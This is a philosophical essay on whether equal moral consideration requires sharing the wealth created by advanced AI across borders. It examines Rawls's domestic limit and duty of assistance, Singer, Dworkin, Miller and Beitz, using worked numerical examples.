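# Equal consideration across borders and the sharing of gains from advanced technology

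## Equal consideration and the domestic limit in Rawls's theory

Global distributive justice is the part of political philosophy that studies how income, wealth and opportunity ought to be shared among people in different countries. Philosophers have long written about wealth and poverty, but until recently they wrote mostly about inequality within a single state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) traces the present debate to *A Theory of Justice* (1971), by the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls set a demanding standard for inequality within a society but offered no comparable standard for inequality between societies.

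Most people in this debate agree that everyone matters equally, wherever they live, but they disagree about what this implies for how money should be distributed. Cosmopolitans hold that principles of justice concern individuals directly and apply across borders. Statists hold that egalitarian principles of distribution presuppose a shared state, and so apply only among members of the same state. This report calls that restriction the domestic limit.

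Suppose artificial intelligence makes a handful of firms, and the countries that tax them, extremely rich. People in those countries can appeal to egalitarian principles to claim a share. If the domestic limit is sound, foreigners cannot, but they may still have other weighty claims on the wealth. A person can have a claim to rescue, or to compensation for a harm, without having a claim to an equal share of anything. The domestic limit would leave foreigners with little claim on the gains only if a claim to an egalitarian share were the only weighty claim anyone could have, which is far from obvious.

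### Three ideas under one phrase

Part of the temptation comes from the phrase "equal consideration", which can mean at least three things.

The broadest principle is equal moral consideration. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer, in the third edition of *Practical Ethics* (2011), defines it as giving equal weight to "the like interests of all those affected by our actions". Equal consideration can require unequal treatment. Singer imagines a rescuer after an earthquake who has two shots of morphine and finds two victims, one in agony with a crushed leg and one in slight pain from a gashed thigh. The rescuer should give both shots to the person with the crushed leg, because even the second shot would relieve more pain for that person than for the other.

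In that case unequal treatment narrows the gap between the two victims, but it can also widen it. Singer changes the story so that one victim has already lost a leg and may lose a toe, while the other may lose a leg, and there are medical supplies for only one of them. Equal consideration favours saving the leg, which helps the person who was already better off. For this reason Singer calls equal consideration a minimal principle of equality. It favours equal incomes only because an extra sum usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and only so far as redistribution does not weaken incentives too much.

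Nothing in the idea of equal consideration limits it to one country. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Singer argued that anyone who accepts impartiality in any form cannot discount people merely because they are far away. *Practical Ethics* extends the point to citizenship by comparing what money could do in rich and poor countries. When it was written, an American family of four counted as poor on less than $22,000 a year, and improving its life noticeably would have taken several thousand dollars. In a developing country, less than $5,000 would have doubled the income of ten families in extreme poverty. Singer allows a modest preference for one's own community, since families and neighbours who look after each other do things that would otherwise need a large bureaucracy, but he thinks existing gaps in wealth decisively outweigh it.

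Non-utilitarians can also accept equal consideration as a starting point. In *All Animals Are Equal* (1986), Singer says that leading moral philosophers, including Rawls, largely agree on some requirement of this kind.

The equal concern of a government is a narrower idea. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin opened *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) with it. On the first page, as quoted in the *Mises Review* (2000), he wrote that a legitimate government must show equal concern for all the citizens "over whom it claims dominion and from whom it claims allegiance". This wording limits the duty to a government's own citizens, who are owed equal concern because the government claims authority over them. Dworkin also held the universal idea. A review of *Sovereign Virtue* in *First Things* sets two of his formulations side by side, one about the equal importance of every human life going well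 and one about a government's equal concern for each member of its community. *Dignified Morality*, an Oxford paper on his later work, finds a similar asymmetry between what people owe fellow members of a political community and what they owe each other beyond it.

Dworkin needed a further step to get from equal concern to a rule for dividing wealth. According to the publisher's summary of *Sovereign Virtue*, the step is that a society's laws and policies largely produce its distribution of wealth, so a government that must treat its citizens as equals is responsible for that distribution. But a critic in the *Mises Review* thought a reader could accept Dworkin's principle without giving it a conventionally egalitarian meaning.

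Egalitarian principles of distributive justice limit how far incomes and opportunities may diverge. A person can consistently hold that a Kenyan's pain counts exactly as much as a Canadian's, that the Canadian government owes equal concern only to the people it governs, and that only Canadians can demand that Canadian inequalities meet an egalitarian test. But consistency alone doesn't justify this position. If everyone's interests count the same, a rule that reserves equal shares for fellow citizens needs a justification that takes account of the foreigners it leaves out.

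### How Rawls derives the difference principle

Rawls's theory is the usual place to look for such a justification. Rawls describes a society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. People live better by cooperating than they would alone, but they also come into conflict because each wants a larger share of what the group produces. Principles of justice settle that conflict.

Rawls's principles of justice apply first to what he calls the basic structure, a society's main political, legal and economic institutions taken as one system. His examples include competitive markets, private property in the means of production, the legal protection of free thought and the monogamous family. Rawls starts with these institutions because they shape a person's prospects from birth. People born into different social positions can expect different lives, and they did nothing to deserve the difference.

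Rawls proposes a thought experiment, the original position, to find fair principles for the basic structure. In it, the parties choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know their class, talents, generation or aims in life, or even how rich their society is. They know general facts of economics and psychology, and they assume that they will want more rather than less of the "primary goods", such as liberty, opportunity, income and wealth, which are useful for almost any plan of life. Each party tries to do well for itself and does not envy the others. Since the parties cannot tell which principles would favour them in particular, they have no basis for bargaining, and Rawls says one can view the choice from the standpoint of a single person picked at random.

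Rawls argues that the parties would reject the rule of maximizing total welfare, because it might require some of them to accept worse lives so that others could have better ones. They would insist on equal basic liberties. For income and wealth, an equal division is the natural starting point, but people without envy have no reason to refuse an inequality that leaves even the poorest better off. This leads to the difference principle, under which inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off group. The principle operates alongside the equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity.

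Rawls illustrates the difference principle with entrepreneurs and unskilled workers. The entrepreneurs' better prospects are justified if they encourage investment and innovation that help the workers, and if reducing them would leave the workers worse off. If reducing them would instead improve the workers' prospects, the inequality is unjust. Rawls does not claim that real economies work this way, only that anyone defending the inequality has to show something of the sort.

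Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, applies this framework to AI in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He notes that *A Theory of Justice* mentions technology only three times, but argues that AI systems fall under its principles once they help decide who gets a loan, welfare support or bail, because they are then part of how the basic structure works. One consequence is that the difference principle applies to how a society designs and uses such systems. The argument gives the citizens of that society a strong claim, but it leaves open what claim someone abroad could make about the same system.

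### The closed society and the law of nations

Rawls limits his theory to a single society before the parties to the original position choose any principles. He aims to give a reasonable account of justice for one society, which he provisionally treats as "a closed system" with no contact with any other. The parties are all members of that society, and the model includes no foreigners whose claims they could reject. Rawls warns that there is no reason to assume in advance that principles for the basic structure will suit every other case, and adds that the law of nations may need different principles, reached in a somewhat different way. In a later essay, *The Law of Peoples* (1993), he describes such isolation as "long in the past now", though he still starts from the closed society and extends the theory outward.

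*A Theory of Justice* covers relations between states in only a few pages, within a discussion of when a citizen may refuse to fight in a war. Rawls imagines a second original position in which the parties represent states but do not know how powerful their own state is or what place they hold within it. He expects "no surprises" in what they would choose: the equality of nations, self-determination, self-defence, the keeping of treaties and limits on the conduct of war. None of these rules concerns the division of wealth. For their content, Rawls refers readers to a textbook of international law.

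The significance of that omission is debatable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Rawls to mean that fairness between states does not require economic justice. That reading fits both the passage and his later work, which adds only a limited duty to help societies that cannot yet sustain just or decent institutions. But Rawls also says in 1971 that he can give only an indication of the principles, and he does not argue there against an international principle of distribution. He comes closest when he says that a just state aims above all to preserve its just institutions, and does not wage war for economic gain or national glory. Representatives with that aim might care little about how rich their country is compared with others. It is less clear that the individuals they represent would be so indifferent, and critics such as Charles Beitz soon asked why the veil should not hide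 a person's nationality along with class and talent.

### A change of scope with the same principle

A small example shows how much depends on the answer. A new technology has made more wealth possible in a country with two groups, one poorer and one richer. A third group lives abroad, and all three are the same size. Only three arrangements are feasible, and the figures are units of primary goods.

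| Arrangement | Poorer group at home | Richer group at home | Group abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality at home | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Growth kept at home | 14 | 30 | 2 |
| Growth shared abroad | 13 | 24 | 6 |

The domestic difference principle compares outcomes for the worst-off group inside the country, which gets 10, 14 or 13. It therefore selects "growth kept at home", even though this is the most unequal of the three. A global difference principle compares outcomes for the worst-off people in the world, who get 2, 2 or 6, and selects "growth shared abroad". The two principles use the same reasoning and differ only in which people they cover.

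Under equal moral consideration, the answer depends on what the units measure. In moving from "growth kept at home" to "growth shared abroad", the two home groups together lose 7 units and the foreign group gains 4, so the total falls from 46 to 43. If the units measure welfare, Singer's principle favours keeping the growth at home. If they measure income, and each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, the principle favours sharing, because the foreign group's income triples while the home groups lose about 7 and 20 percent of theirs. So someone can reject the global difference principle and still conclude that foreigners' interests justify sharing the growth.

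The result also depends on which home group bears the loss. In a fourth arrangement, 14/24/6, the richer home group bears all of it. The poorer home group has 14 whether or not the foreigners gain, so the ordinary domestic difference principle ranks this arrangement equal to "growth kept at home". Rawls mentions a stricter "lexical" version, which breaks ties by looking at the next group up and would keep the 6 units with the rich. He says he will always use the simpler version.

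The inference against foreigners gets most of its force from the possibility that the 6 units could go to the poorer group at home instead. In that case, the domestic difference principle would send them there. Rawls says the principle is, strictly speaking, a maximizing one, so it has no stopping point while the poorest citizens could still have more. If claims of that kind always came before claims from abroad, even an enormous windfall could stay inside the country. Whether they do come first depends on how to weigh domestic claims against foreign ones, and a theory of a closed society includes no foreign claims to weigh.

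### Profits, access and the capacity to build

AI produces at least three things that a foreigner might want a share of: the profits, access to the technology, and the capacity to build it. The discussion so far has treated these gains as a single sum of money, but a country can have one without the others. For example, its hospitals might use a foreign company's model every day while its treasury receives none of the company's profits and none of its engineers could build a replacement.

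Profits behave like the units in the table, since nobody at home can spend a dollar that is sent abroad. The domestic limit therefore matters most for profits.

Access is different, because one group can use a piece of software without taking it away from another. Running AI models uses chips and electricity, but extending access can cost far less than it is worth to the people who receive it. In the extreme case, the country could offer its foreign neighbours 14/30/6, which leaves both home groups exactly where "growth kept at home" left them. Equal moral consideration gives the country a reason to make this offer, and the domestic difference principle gives it no reason not to. Someone who believes in the domestic limit could accept all of this without changing their mind about equal shares.

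Building the technology takes chips, power, data and trained people. Sharing that capacity may create a competitor, and the home country could then lose income or some of its security in a way it would not by selling access. The case for sharing capacity is also less about income than about dependence. A country that relies on a foreign supplier for its hospitals or public administration can lose the service if the supplier or its government withdraws it. This concern looks closer to self-determination, which is on Rawls's 1971 list, than to anything in the difference principle. A share of the profits would not by itself remove the dependence, so a country might reasonably prefer a smaller sum that came with the training and hardware to run its own systems.

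## Rawls and Miller on peoples' responsibility for their own prosperity

The best case for the domestic limit appeals to a people's wish to control its own affairs, the same wish that leads a country to prefer training and hardware to a larger sum of money. People who govern themselves decide how much to save, what to teach in schools and how to balance work against leisure, and over time those decisions affect how rich they become. If a global rule kept evening out the results, each society would have to share the gains from sacrifices that only its own members had made. On this view, foreigners count for just as much as citizens and can demand a working government of their own, but once they have one, they are responsible for their own prosperity.

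Rawls makes this case in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which grew out of his 1993 essay. David Miller, a British political theorist, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. Kamminga (2003), in *On global justice*, classes both as "social" liberals, who treat international justice as fairness to societies rather than to persons.

### What the representatives of peoples agree on

Rawls asks which rules liberal societies could accept for dealing with one another. He calls these societies peoples, to distinguish them from states that pursue wealth and power whenever they can gain by it. A people has a shared government and political culture, and it keeps to fair terms even when it could benefit from breaking them. Its basic aims are to protect its territory, independence and free institutions, to look after its citizens, and to have the respect of other peoples. They do not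 include becoming richer than its neighbours.

*The Law of Peoples* reuses the second original position from *A Theory of Justice*, but each party now represents a people instead of a state. The parties do not know their people's size, strength, natural resources or level of economic development. They do know that conditions at home are good enough for constitutional democracy. So while a party in the original position for a single society has to allow for the possibility that it represents someone at the very bottom, no party here can turn out to represent a society that is currently too poor or disorganized to govern itself. This gives the parties less reason to bargain for a share of other peoples' wealth.

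They accept eight principles, which in shortened form are:

1. Peoples respect one another's freedom and independence.
2. They keep their treaties.
3. They are equal parties to the agreements that bind them.
4. They do not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. They may go to war in self-defence, but not for other reasons.
6. They honour human rights.
7. They observe limits on how they fight.
8. They assist peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent regime.

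None of Rawls's eight principles governs how much wealth one people may have compared with another. The parties never consider such a rule, because Rawls gives them no list of alternatives and has them debate only how to interpret the eight principles. Samuel Freeman, a leading defender of this view, reports in *Rawls* (2007) that critics find the restriction arbitrary and even question-begging. Rawls does explain that peoples would reject utilitarianism because no people would agree, as a first principle, that another people's gains can outweigh its own hardships. But this doesn't give them a reason to reject a global difference principle, which rules out that kind of trade-off too.

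Rawls then repeats the exercise for "decent" peoples, which respect basic human rights and consult their members but need not be democratic. He expects them to accept the same eight principles and concludes that liberal peoples should treat them as equals.

Rawls also gives three reasons to object to inequality within one society: the poor suffer, others may treat them as inferiors, and the rich may dominate politics. He thinks none of these justifies narrowing the gap between peoples once each has a decent government. By then, assistance will have dealt with the suffering. Citizens of the poorer country will have no good reason to feel inferior, since their people decides for itself how much wealth matters and can save more or borrow if it wants to be richer. Fair rules for trade and for international organizations protect its equal standing.

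The last of these answers is the least secure where one side controls an important technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on Rawls's own terms, an inequality would be objectionable if it stopped peoples from negotiating treaties as equals, though Rawls would think this unlikely among well-ordered peoples. His account of trade also assumes that the larger economies do not monopolize markets or form cartels. If a few firms in one or two countries supplied all the world's advanced AI, that assumption could fail, and foreigners could then object to prices and terms of access without relying on any egalitarian principle. Rawls says that peoples must correct the "unjustified distributive effects" of their joint organizations. But he never gives a baseline for measuring those effects, an omission Kamminga (2018) criticizes in *The Internal-Rawlsian Unsustainability of Rawls's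 Duty of Assistance*.

### Whom the duty of assistance helps, and when it stops

The eighth principle is the only one that might require large transfers. It was missing from the list in the 1993 essay, which discussed assistance only as a response to unfavourable conditions.

All well-ordered peoples, liberal or decent, owe this duty to "burdened societies", which are not aggressive but lack the political traditions, the skills and often the material or technological resources they would need to become well-ordered. Christian Barry, in *International Political Theory and the Real World*, explains that a burdened society is unable to protect its people's basic rights, while what Rawls calls an outlaw state is unwilling to. The duty holds whatever caused the burden, even if the society brought it on itself. Donors may not insist that the society become a liberal democracy, since a decent regime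 is enough.

Maffettone (2017), in *Rawls' Duty of Assistance*, stresses that a society can be burdened without being poor and well-ordered without being rich, so poverty does not determine which societies are owed assistance. A country could earn a great deal from oil and still qualify for help with its courts and ministries.

The target is a society that can manage its own affairs and join the well-ordered peoples. Its members must also be able to meet their basic needs, which Rawls defines as going well beyond survival to include whatever they need to take advantage of the rights, liberties and opportunities of their society.

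Once a society reaches the target, the duty to assist it ends, even if it is still relatively poor. Rawls compares this to the duty to save for future generations. A generation must save until its society can support just institutions. After that, it may go on getting richer, but justice no longer requires it to. He thinks assistance has the same purpose, and so it also has a stopping point, which the difference principle lacks.

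Rawls doubts that money will usually be the main form of assistance. He says funds are often essential, but handing them out will not by itself correct political injustice. He believes that a people's wealth depends mostly on its political culture, and he admits that nobody has an easy recipe for changing one. He cites the economist Amartya Sen, who studied four famines and found that food production had not fallen far enough to make famine unavoidable. Governments had failed to get the available food to people. Rawls also cites the Indian state of Kerala, where women gained education, property and political influence. Its birth rate fell from 3.0 in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991, below China's, without China's coercive policies. Rawls therefore puts more weight on advice, human rights and the position of women.

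Barry adds that financial aid can fail or do harm. It can crowd out private business, give ministries more money than they can manage, or make a country's exports less competitive. Economists disagree about how often this happens, so he thinks a principle of assistance should leave open what form the help takes, and that this should be decided based on evidence.

Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, objects that Rawls would have rich countries meet the basic needs of the poor only as part of the larger project of building institutions, although tens of millions may die before it succeeds. Rawls does mention mutual help in famine and drought, but as an arrangement among peoples, and burdened societies do not yet belong to it. A duty to rescue individuals would need another basis, such as equal moral consideration.

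### What technology transfer the duty would require

Rawls says that burdened societies often lack technology, so the duty of assistance must sometimes require well-ordered peoples to supply it. Freeman says the duty may demand extensive, continuing help with education, infrastructure, agriculture and technology until a society is capable of political, economic and social independence. Neither he nor Rawls says how much technology the duty requires.

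Given this target, one way to decide whether the duty covers a technology is to ask whether the society could become well-ordered without it. A country with very few doctors might need diagnostic software to meet its people's medical needs, and a government might need a reliable tax database before it can pay for schools. The duty would then cover the software and the database, along with the training to use them. It would rarely cover a factory for advanced chips, because many well-ordered countries manage without one.

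This threshold can rise over time. Basic needs depend on what people must have to take part in their own society, and that changes when courts, schools and employers start to rely on AI. A country that can do without AI today might need it in twenty years. But the threshold depends on life in the recipient country, so a breakthrough abroad doesn't automatically raise it.

The target also gives a reason to prefer help that leaves the recipient in charge, so dependence on a foreign supplier is a concern here too. Trained engineers, local computing capacity and models that the country can run itself would reduce that dependence, and a treaty that guarantees access might make it safer. Independence in Rawls's sense is compatible with trade, so the duty does not require every country to produce its own AI.

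After the cut-off, none of these claims entitles a country to assistance. A well-ordered country whose AI sector is ten years behind the leader's could ask for fair terms of trade but could not demand help to catch up.

### Two pairs of countries

Rawls defends the cut-off with two examples. In the first, two liberal or decent countries start with the same wealth and population. One decides to industrialize and save more, while the other prefers a more pastoral and leisurely life. Some decades later, the first is twice as wealthy as the second. Rawls thinks the first plainly should not have to pay a tax to the second.

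In the second example, both countries start with high population growth, and both guarantee the elements of equal justice for women. The first emphasizes these elements more, its women flourish in politics and business, and its population gradually stops growing. In the second, the birth rate stays high because of religious and social values that its women freely hold. The first country again ends up twice as wealthy as the second, and Rawls again finds a tax unacceptable.

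Suppose wealth per head in the first pair starts at 100 in each country and ends at 200 in the industrial country and 100 in the other. Rawls says that under a global egalitarian principle without a target, taxes would flow as long as one people had less than the other. That is true of strict equality, but a global difference principle could stop short of equality, at the point where higher taxes would discourage saving so much that the poorer country received less. It would still require transferring a share of the industrial country's gains every year to people who had turned down the work that produced them.

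Freeman points out that both examples assume every reasonable member of the poorer society freely endorses the policy that keeps it poorer. He argues that compensating them anyway would deny that people are responsible for the consequences of their choices. He notes that this goes well beyond luck egalitarianism, the view that justice should correct inequalities due to luck but leave those due to choice.

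For the same reason, the examples give Rawls less support than he needs. A luck egalitarian can agree with him about both pairs and still object to inequalities that nobody chose. The countries in each pair also start out equal. If one had started with twice the other's wealth, and both had then saved at the same rate with the same returns, it would still be twice as wealthy decades later, and thrift would not explain the difference. Rawls would reply that the poorer country already has enough if it is well-ordered, and has a claim to assistance if it isn't. But that reply depends on the idea that a people can claim no more than enough, which the examples about saving and birth rates do not establish.

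An AI windfall fits the first pair only to the extent that the country's own saving and policies produced it. For the rest of the windfall, Rawls relies on his belief that political culture matters more than resources or luck. That belief is an empirical claim about why countries become rich.

A reviewer in the *Mises Review* raises the opposite objection to Rawls, asking why industrious citizens may not keep what they have earned if an industrious country may. Freeman answers that the cases differ because, within a society, the difference principle guides the design of property law, contracts and taxation, which citizens impose on each other and which make their incomes possible. No world legislature writes such rules for everyone, so a global tax would reallocate wealth that separate systems had already produced.

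This answer makes the domestic limit depend on how the world is organized. Freeman accepts this, and allows that a partial distributive principle might suit global economic institutions if they became extensive enough. He also allows that Rawls could have supported temporary redistribution to make up for past exploitation.

Rawls is also less hostile to sharing than his two examples suggest. He imagines two just societies, one of which has a poorer worst-off group than the other, and a transfer that would help that group while leaving both societies just. The Law of Peoples, he says, is "indifferent" between making the transfer and not making it. So a rich country does nothing wrong by sharing its gains with a poorer, well-ordered one, though the poorer country cannot demand it.

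### Miller on nations, measurement and a global minimum

In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), Miller starts from nations as communities that people identify with and that act over time, rather than using Rawls's second original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes nationalists of this kind as holding the fairly modest thesis that nationality has some moral relevance and that principles that are right within a nation may not be right for the world.

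Miller separates two kinds of responsibility. People have outcome responsibility when it is fair for them, individually or as a group, to keep the gains and bear the losses from their conduct. Remedial responsibility is the duty to put a bad situation right, whoever caused it. If a man gambles away his wages, he has outcome responsibility for having no food, but his neighbours may still have a duty to feed him.

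Miller argues that nations can have outcome responsibility by comparing them to an employee-run firm. A majority of the employees votes to keep a process that pollutes a river, and a minority votes for a cleaner one. Miller thinks the minority must help pay for the clean-up, because they share the firm's benefits and had a fair chance to influence the decision. Similarly, members of a nation share in its benefits and help sustain the culture behind its policies. The comparison works best for open, democratic countries. Miller accepts that it weakens under autocracy or foreign rule, when the government's acts may not really be the nation's.

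Miller's second argument is that opportunities in different countries are hard to compare. Equal opportunity across the world would have to mean opportunities of equal value rather than identical ones, since nobody expects an Icelander to have the same chance as an Indian of becoming a star of Hindi cinema. We would then need a way to judge which opportunities are equal in value. Miller illustrates the difficulty with two villages. If one has a football pitch and the other a tennis court, we can call them equal in sports facilities. If one has a school but no church and the other a church but no school, no neutral category makes them equal. Within a nation, a shared culture helps to settle how much education, religion or leisure counts. Different nations often don't agree on this.

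This is a good objection to fine comparisons, such as between Portugal and South Korea, but it is much weaker against large gaps. A child with no school, clinic or safe water has worse opportunities than a child with all three, by any culture's standards. Miller can reply that we can already condemn such cases by appealing to a global minimum, without appealing to equality. The objection is also weaker when it comes to dividing money. Governments can count an AI company's profits even if they disagree about what makes a good life, though the same sum will not buy the same quality of life everywhere.

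Miller proposes a global minimum. Everyone has human rights to what a person needs for a decent life in any society, including food, shelter, physical security, health care, education and basic freedoms. He distinguishes these from the further needs that come with membership of a particular society, so his minimum stays the same as a country modernizes, while Rawls's target can change. But Miller's minimum belongs to individuals, so a hungry person can invoke it whether the local government is burdened, outlaw or competent. In both theories, claims to a share of foreign wealth end once a threshold is met.

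### People who had no say

Responsibility is easiest to accept when the people who bear the consequences of a decision made it, but often they did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Rawls's tolerance of decent but undemocratic peoples could leave individuals poor because of policies they had no hand in choosing. It also reports an objection by Kok-Chor Tan, a cosmopolitan critic, that Rawls stretches toleration too far by extending it from citizens with illiberal beliefs inside a liberal society to illiberal political systems.

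Freeman's defence is that all members of a well-ordered decent society accept its conception of the common good, even if they dispute particular laws. But people can agree on the common good without having a say over the savings rate. Someone could endorse the state religion, oppose the government's economic policy, and have no vote to change it. Miller's comparison with the firm does not help Rawls here, because it depends on people having a fair chance to influence the decision.

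Many of the poorest people live under governments that are neither liberal nor decent. Rawls and Miller don't blame them for their poverty. Rawls's duty of assistance applies whatever the cause of a society's burdens, and Miller holds nations less responsible under autocracy. Yet both hold that these people can claim only enough to reach a threshold. If responsibility for past choices were the whole reason for that limit, people with no such responsibility should be able to claim more.

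The problem arises in every society, because even in a perfect democracy children did not vote for the policies that shaped their prospects. In Rawls's first pair, the wealth gap appears only after some decades, when many of those who chose leisure are old or dead. Their grandchildren are poorer than the grandchildren in the industrial country because of earlier generations' choices about leisure and saving. Many of the poorer children in the second pair would not have existed under a different population policy, so they can hardly complain that the policy made them worse off, but they can still say that they have less than other children through no choice of their own.

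Within a single society, Rawls takes this complaint seriously. He does not let parents' thrift or idleness determine what their children may expect, and fair equality of opportunity is meant partly to correct for it. Miller replies that people who inherit a nation's territory, institutions and wealth cannot reasonably disown the debts and disadvantages that come with them. This argument is persuasive when applied to someone who has inherited a good deal, but less so for a child who has inherited mostly disadvantages.

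A better defence does not claim that poorer children are responsible for anything. Parents who choose a way of life for their society choose partly for their descendants. If a global authority reset every country's position with each generation, no people could make a lasting choice between industry and leisure, and self-government would cover only decisions about the present. This seems to me the strongest argument for Rawls's view, but it supports only a limit on redistribution. A country, like a household, can plan around a moderate and predictable tax on its gains and still choose its own way of life.

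### How much the duty asks of donors

Even with its cut-off, the duty of assistance could absorb a large part of a windfall. Freeman reads it as a duty of justice, on a par with saving for future generations. Rawls requires a society to set aside just savings before it works out anyone's share under the difference principle, and Freeman suggests that assistance likewise comes before the claims of the poor at home. In the earlier example, the group abroad had 2 units when the home country kept its growth. If that group needs 5 to sustain decent institutions, the home country must first supply the missing 3. This rules out "growth kept at home" but allows "growth shared abroad", even though the poorer group at home then has 13 units instead of 14.

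In *How Demanding Is the Duty of Assistance?*, Navin (2013) doubts that Rawls's duty of assistance would cost rich countries far more than they now spend, though he says many of Rawls's critics and supporters agree that it would. He argues that a demanding goal need not require demanding sacrifices. He compares assistance to the natural duty of mutual aid in *A Theory of Justice*, which people owe to anyone in need, whether or not they share institutions. Rawls releases people from that duty when fulfilling it would burden them considerably. Navin infers that a society need not help others in ways that would rapidly or radically change its own way of life. He thinks the duty therefore doesn't require some of the most effective measures against poverty, such as looser immigration rules and support for export-led growth in poor countries.

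Maffettone has the opposite worry. If a society's fortunes depend on its institutions, and well-ordered peoples must help every society become well-ordered, then they must help reshape the politics of every burdened society. Few cosmopolitans ask for so much. Maffettone would focus instead on human rights and incentives for reform. He objects to the size of the task, whereas Navin estimates how much donors must give, so both could be right.

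In a later paper, Kamminga questions whether Rawls can justify the duty of assistance at all. He agrees with Rawls in rejecting global egalitarian principles, but argues that the parties to the second original position represent only well-ordered peoples, so it is unclear why they would bind themselves to help anyone else. David Reidy, a defender of Rawls whom Kamminga quotes, answers that any people might become burdened one day, so all of them would accept mutual insurance. Kamminga replies that such a collapse is very unlikely among Rawls's ideal peoples, and that insurance among members does not explain a duty to societies that were never members. He concludes that, apart from a duty to correct harms, assistance is at best admirable and optional.

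The natural duties look like a firmer basis for assistance, since people owe them to outsiders too. Hugo Seleme's *A Rawlsian Dual Duty Of Assistance* (2010) derives the duty of assistance from the natural duty of justice, and adds a requirement to help maintain well-ordered institutions abroad. On this view, if foreign AI disrupted a country's economy badly enough to threaten its institutions, the country could claim help before it became a burdened society.

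Anyone who appeals to mutual aid instead has to accept some limit on how much donors must sacrifice. But a windfall lets donors give more before they reach that limit. Giving away part of a new fortune, before anyone has come to depend on it, changes how people live much less than opening borders might. So even on Navin's reading, a country with large gains from AI would owe more than it did before, for as long as burdened societies remain.

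## Beitz and Pogge on applying Rawls's principles worldwide

Rawls's duty of assistance ends once a society can run its own affairs, however rich other societies become. Charles Beitz, an American political theorist, thinks anyone who accepts Rawls's theory at home should go further. He first argued for this in *Justice and international relations* (1975) and developed it in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). Rawls had not yet proposed a duty to assist other peoples, so Beitz was responding to the few pages on the law of nations in *A Theory of Justice*. In *Fifty Years of Global Justice* (2018), Beitz recalls that Rawls's neglect of the subject was especially striking at a time of growing conflict between rich and poor countries. In 1974 the United Nations General Assembly called for a new international economic order.

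Beitz argues against people who want strong equality at home but none across borders. He doesn't try to show that Rawls is right, and he says that anyone who rejects Rawls's theory for a single country has that much less reason to accept a global version.

### Resources in a world of self-sufficient states

Beitz begins by granting Rawls's assumption that societies are more or less self-sufficient and trade very little. Even then, he thinks, Rawls has left something out. His argument has five steps:

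1. Natural resources are scarce and unevenly spread, and a society needs adequate access to them if its institutions are to work.
2. Nobody deserves the resources under their feet, and nobody has any other special claim to them before someone appropriates them.
3. People who take scarce resources therefore owe a justification to those who go without.
4. The parties to the international original position do not know what resources their own societies have.
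5. They would therefore agree to a "resource redistribution principle", which gives each society a fair chance to develop just political institutions and an economy that can meet its members' basic needs.

None of these steps involves trade. Beitz points out that Rawls's natural duties, such as mutual aid, also bind people who share no institutions, so Rawls can't say that all obligations come from cooperation.

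Beitz leaves open how to calculate the shares. They might follow population alone, or also reward the effort of extraction and allow for the needs of different economies. The principle is that each person has an equal initial claim to the world's resources, and that unequal shares are acceptable if they most benefit those who get the least. This seems more demanding than step 5. A country with no oil but with good courts and enough food has already reached the target in step 5, which resembles the one Rawls later set for assistance, but it could still complain that its share of the world's resources is too small. Beitz describes the principle both as an equal claim to resources and as a means of reaching the target in step 5, and the two descriptions lead to different conclusions about this country.

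On either reading, the principle conflicts with international law. In the early 1960s a United Nations resolution declared that states have "permanent sovereignty" over their natural resources. Beitz considers this unjust on its face, but he takes into account that the resolution was meant to protect developing countries from foreign mining companies. He also thinks the countries that consume most of the world's resources have already taken more than their share.

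Beitz treats resources differently from personal talents. Rawls says people don't deserve their talents either, and he lets the difference principle govern what they can earn from them. Beitz gives two reasons why critics find this hard to accept. Having a talent seems to entitle a person to use it, whether or not they deserve it. People also shape who they are by deciding which talents to develop, so interfering with a talent can mean interfering with a person. A pianist can take pride in playing Beethoven's *Appassionata*, but it would be odd for someone to take the same kind of pride in diamonds under their back yard. Resources are "out there" until someone takes them. So a reader who thinks Rawls is wrong about talents can still accept Beitz's argument about resources.

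The first step is the weakest, because it is unclear how much natural resources contribute to a country's wealth. In an afterword to the 1999 edition of his book, Beitz calls the question unsettled and notes that resource-rich developing countries have tended to grow more slowly than resource-poor ones. If minerals and land explain little of the gap between rich and poor countries, redistributing them would not close much of it.

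### The world economy as one scheme of cooperation

Beitz then drops the assumption of self-sufficiency. His second argument runs as follows:

1. Principles of distributive justice apply wherever social activity, organized by institutions and practices, produces benefits or burdens that would not otherwise exist.
2. International trade and investment, and the rules that govern them, produce such benefits and burdens.
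3. National borders therefore don't mark the limits of social cooperation, and the parties to the original position should not know which country they belong to.
4. Rawls's reasons for the difference principle do not depend on the size of the group.
5. If those reasons succeed within one country, the parties would therefore choose the difference principle for the whole world.

The first premise broadens Rawls's description of society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. Beitz observes that the slaves of an ancient Greek city did not cooperate willingly and may have gained nothing from living there, yet we can still ask whether the city treated them justly. For the same reason, a poor country can make claims of justice even if it gains nothing from trade.

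The second premise is weaker in the book than in the article. In 1975 Beitz relied partly on dependency theory, which blames the poverty of poor countries largely on their economic relations with rich ones. In 1979 he called this "excessive". His argument needs only the claim that international economic relations create large gains and losses, which he considers beyond dispute. He adds that an argument for a principle of justice could hardly start from the premise that the present distribution is unjust, since we need the principle to judge that.

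The rules Beitz has in mind cover much more than tariffs. International financial institutions influence exchange rates and flows of capital, treaties protect foreign investors from expropriation without compensation, and international law gives each government exclusive control of its territory. A government can in theory withdraw from these arrangements, as Albania and Cambodia had done when he was writing. But a poor country with a single export crop would suffer badly if it left, and it has little power to negotiate better terms if it stays.

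Beitz's global difference principle applies to persons, so the group it favours need not be the population of any one country. It could require a poor country to reduce inequality at home as well as requiring rich countries to send money abroad. The strongest reason given earlier for keeping a windfall at home was that the country's poorer citizens could still use it. Beitz replies that a domestic principle is a genuine principle of justice only if it is consistent with the principles for the whole global scheme, so a rich society can't cite its own pursuit of equality as a reason to keep wealth that a poorer society helped to produce. He suggests that rich states might be allowed some extra redistribution at home, but only after meeting a threshold of obligations abroad.

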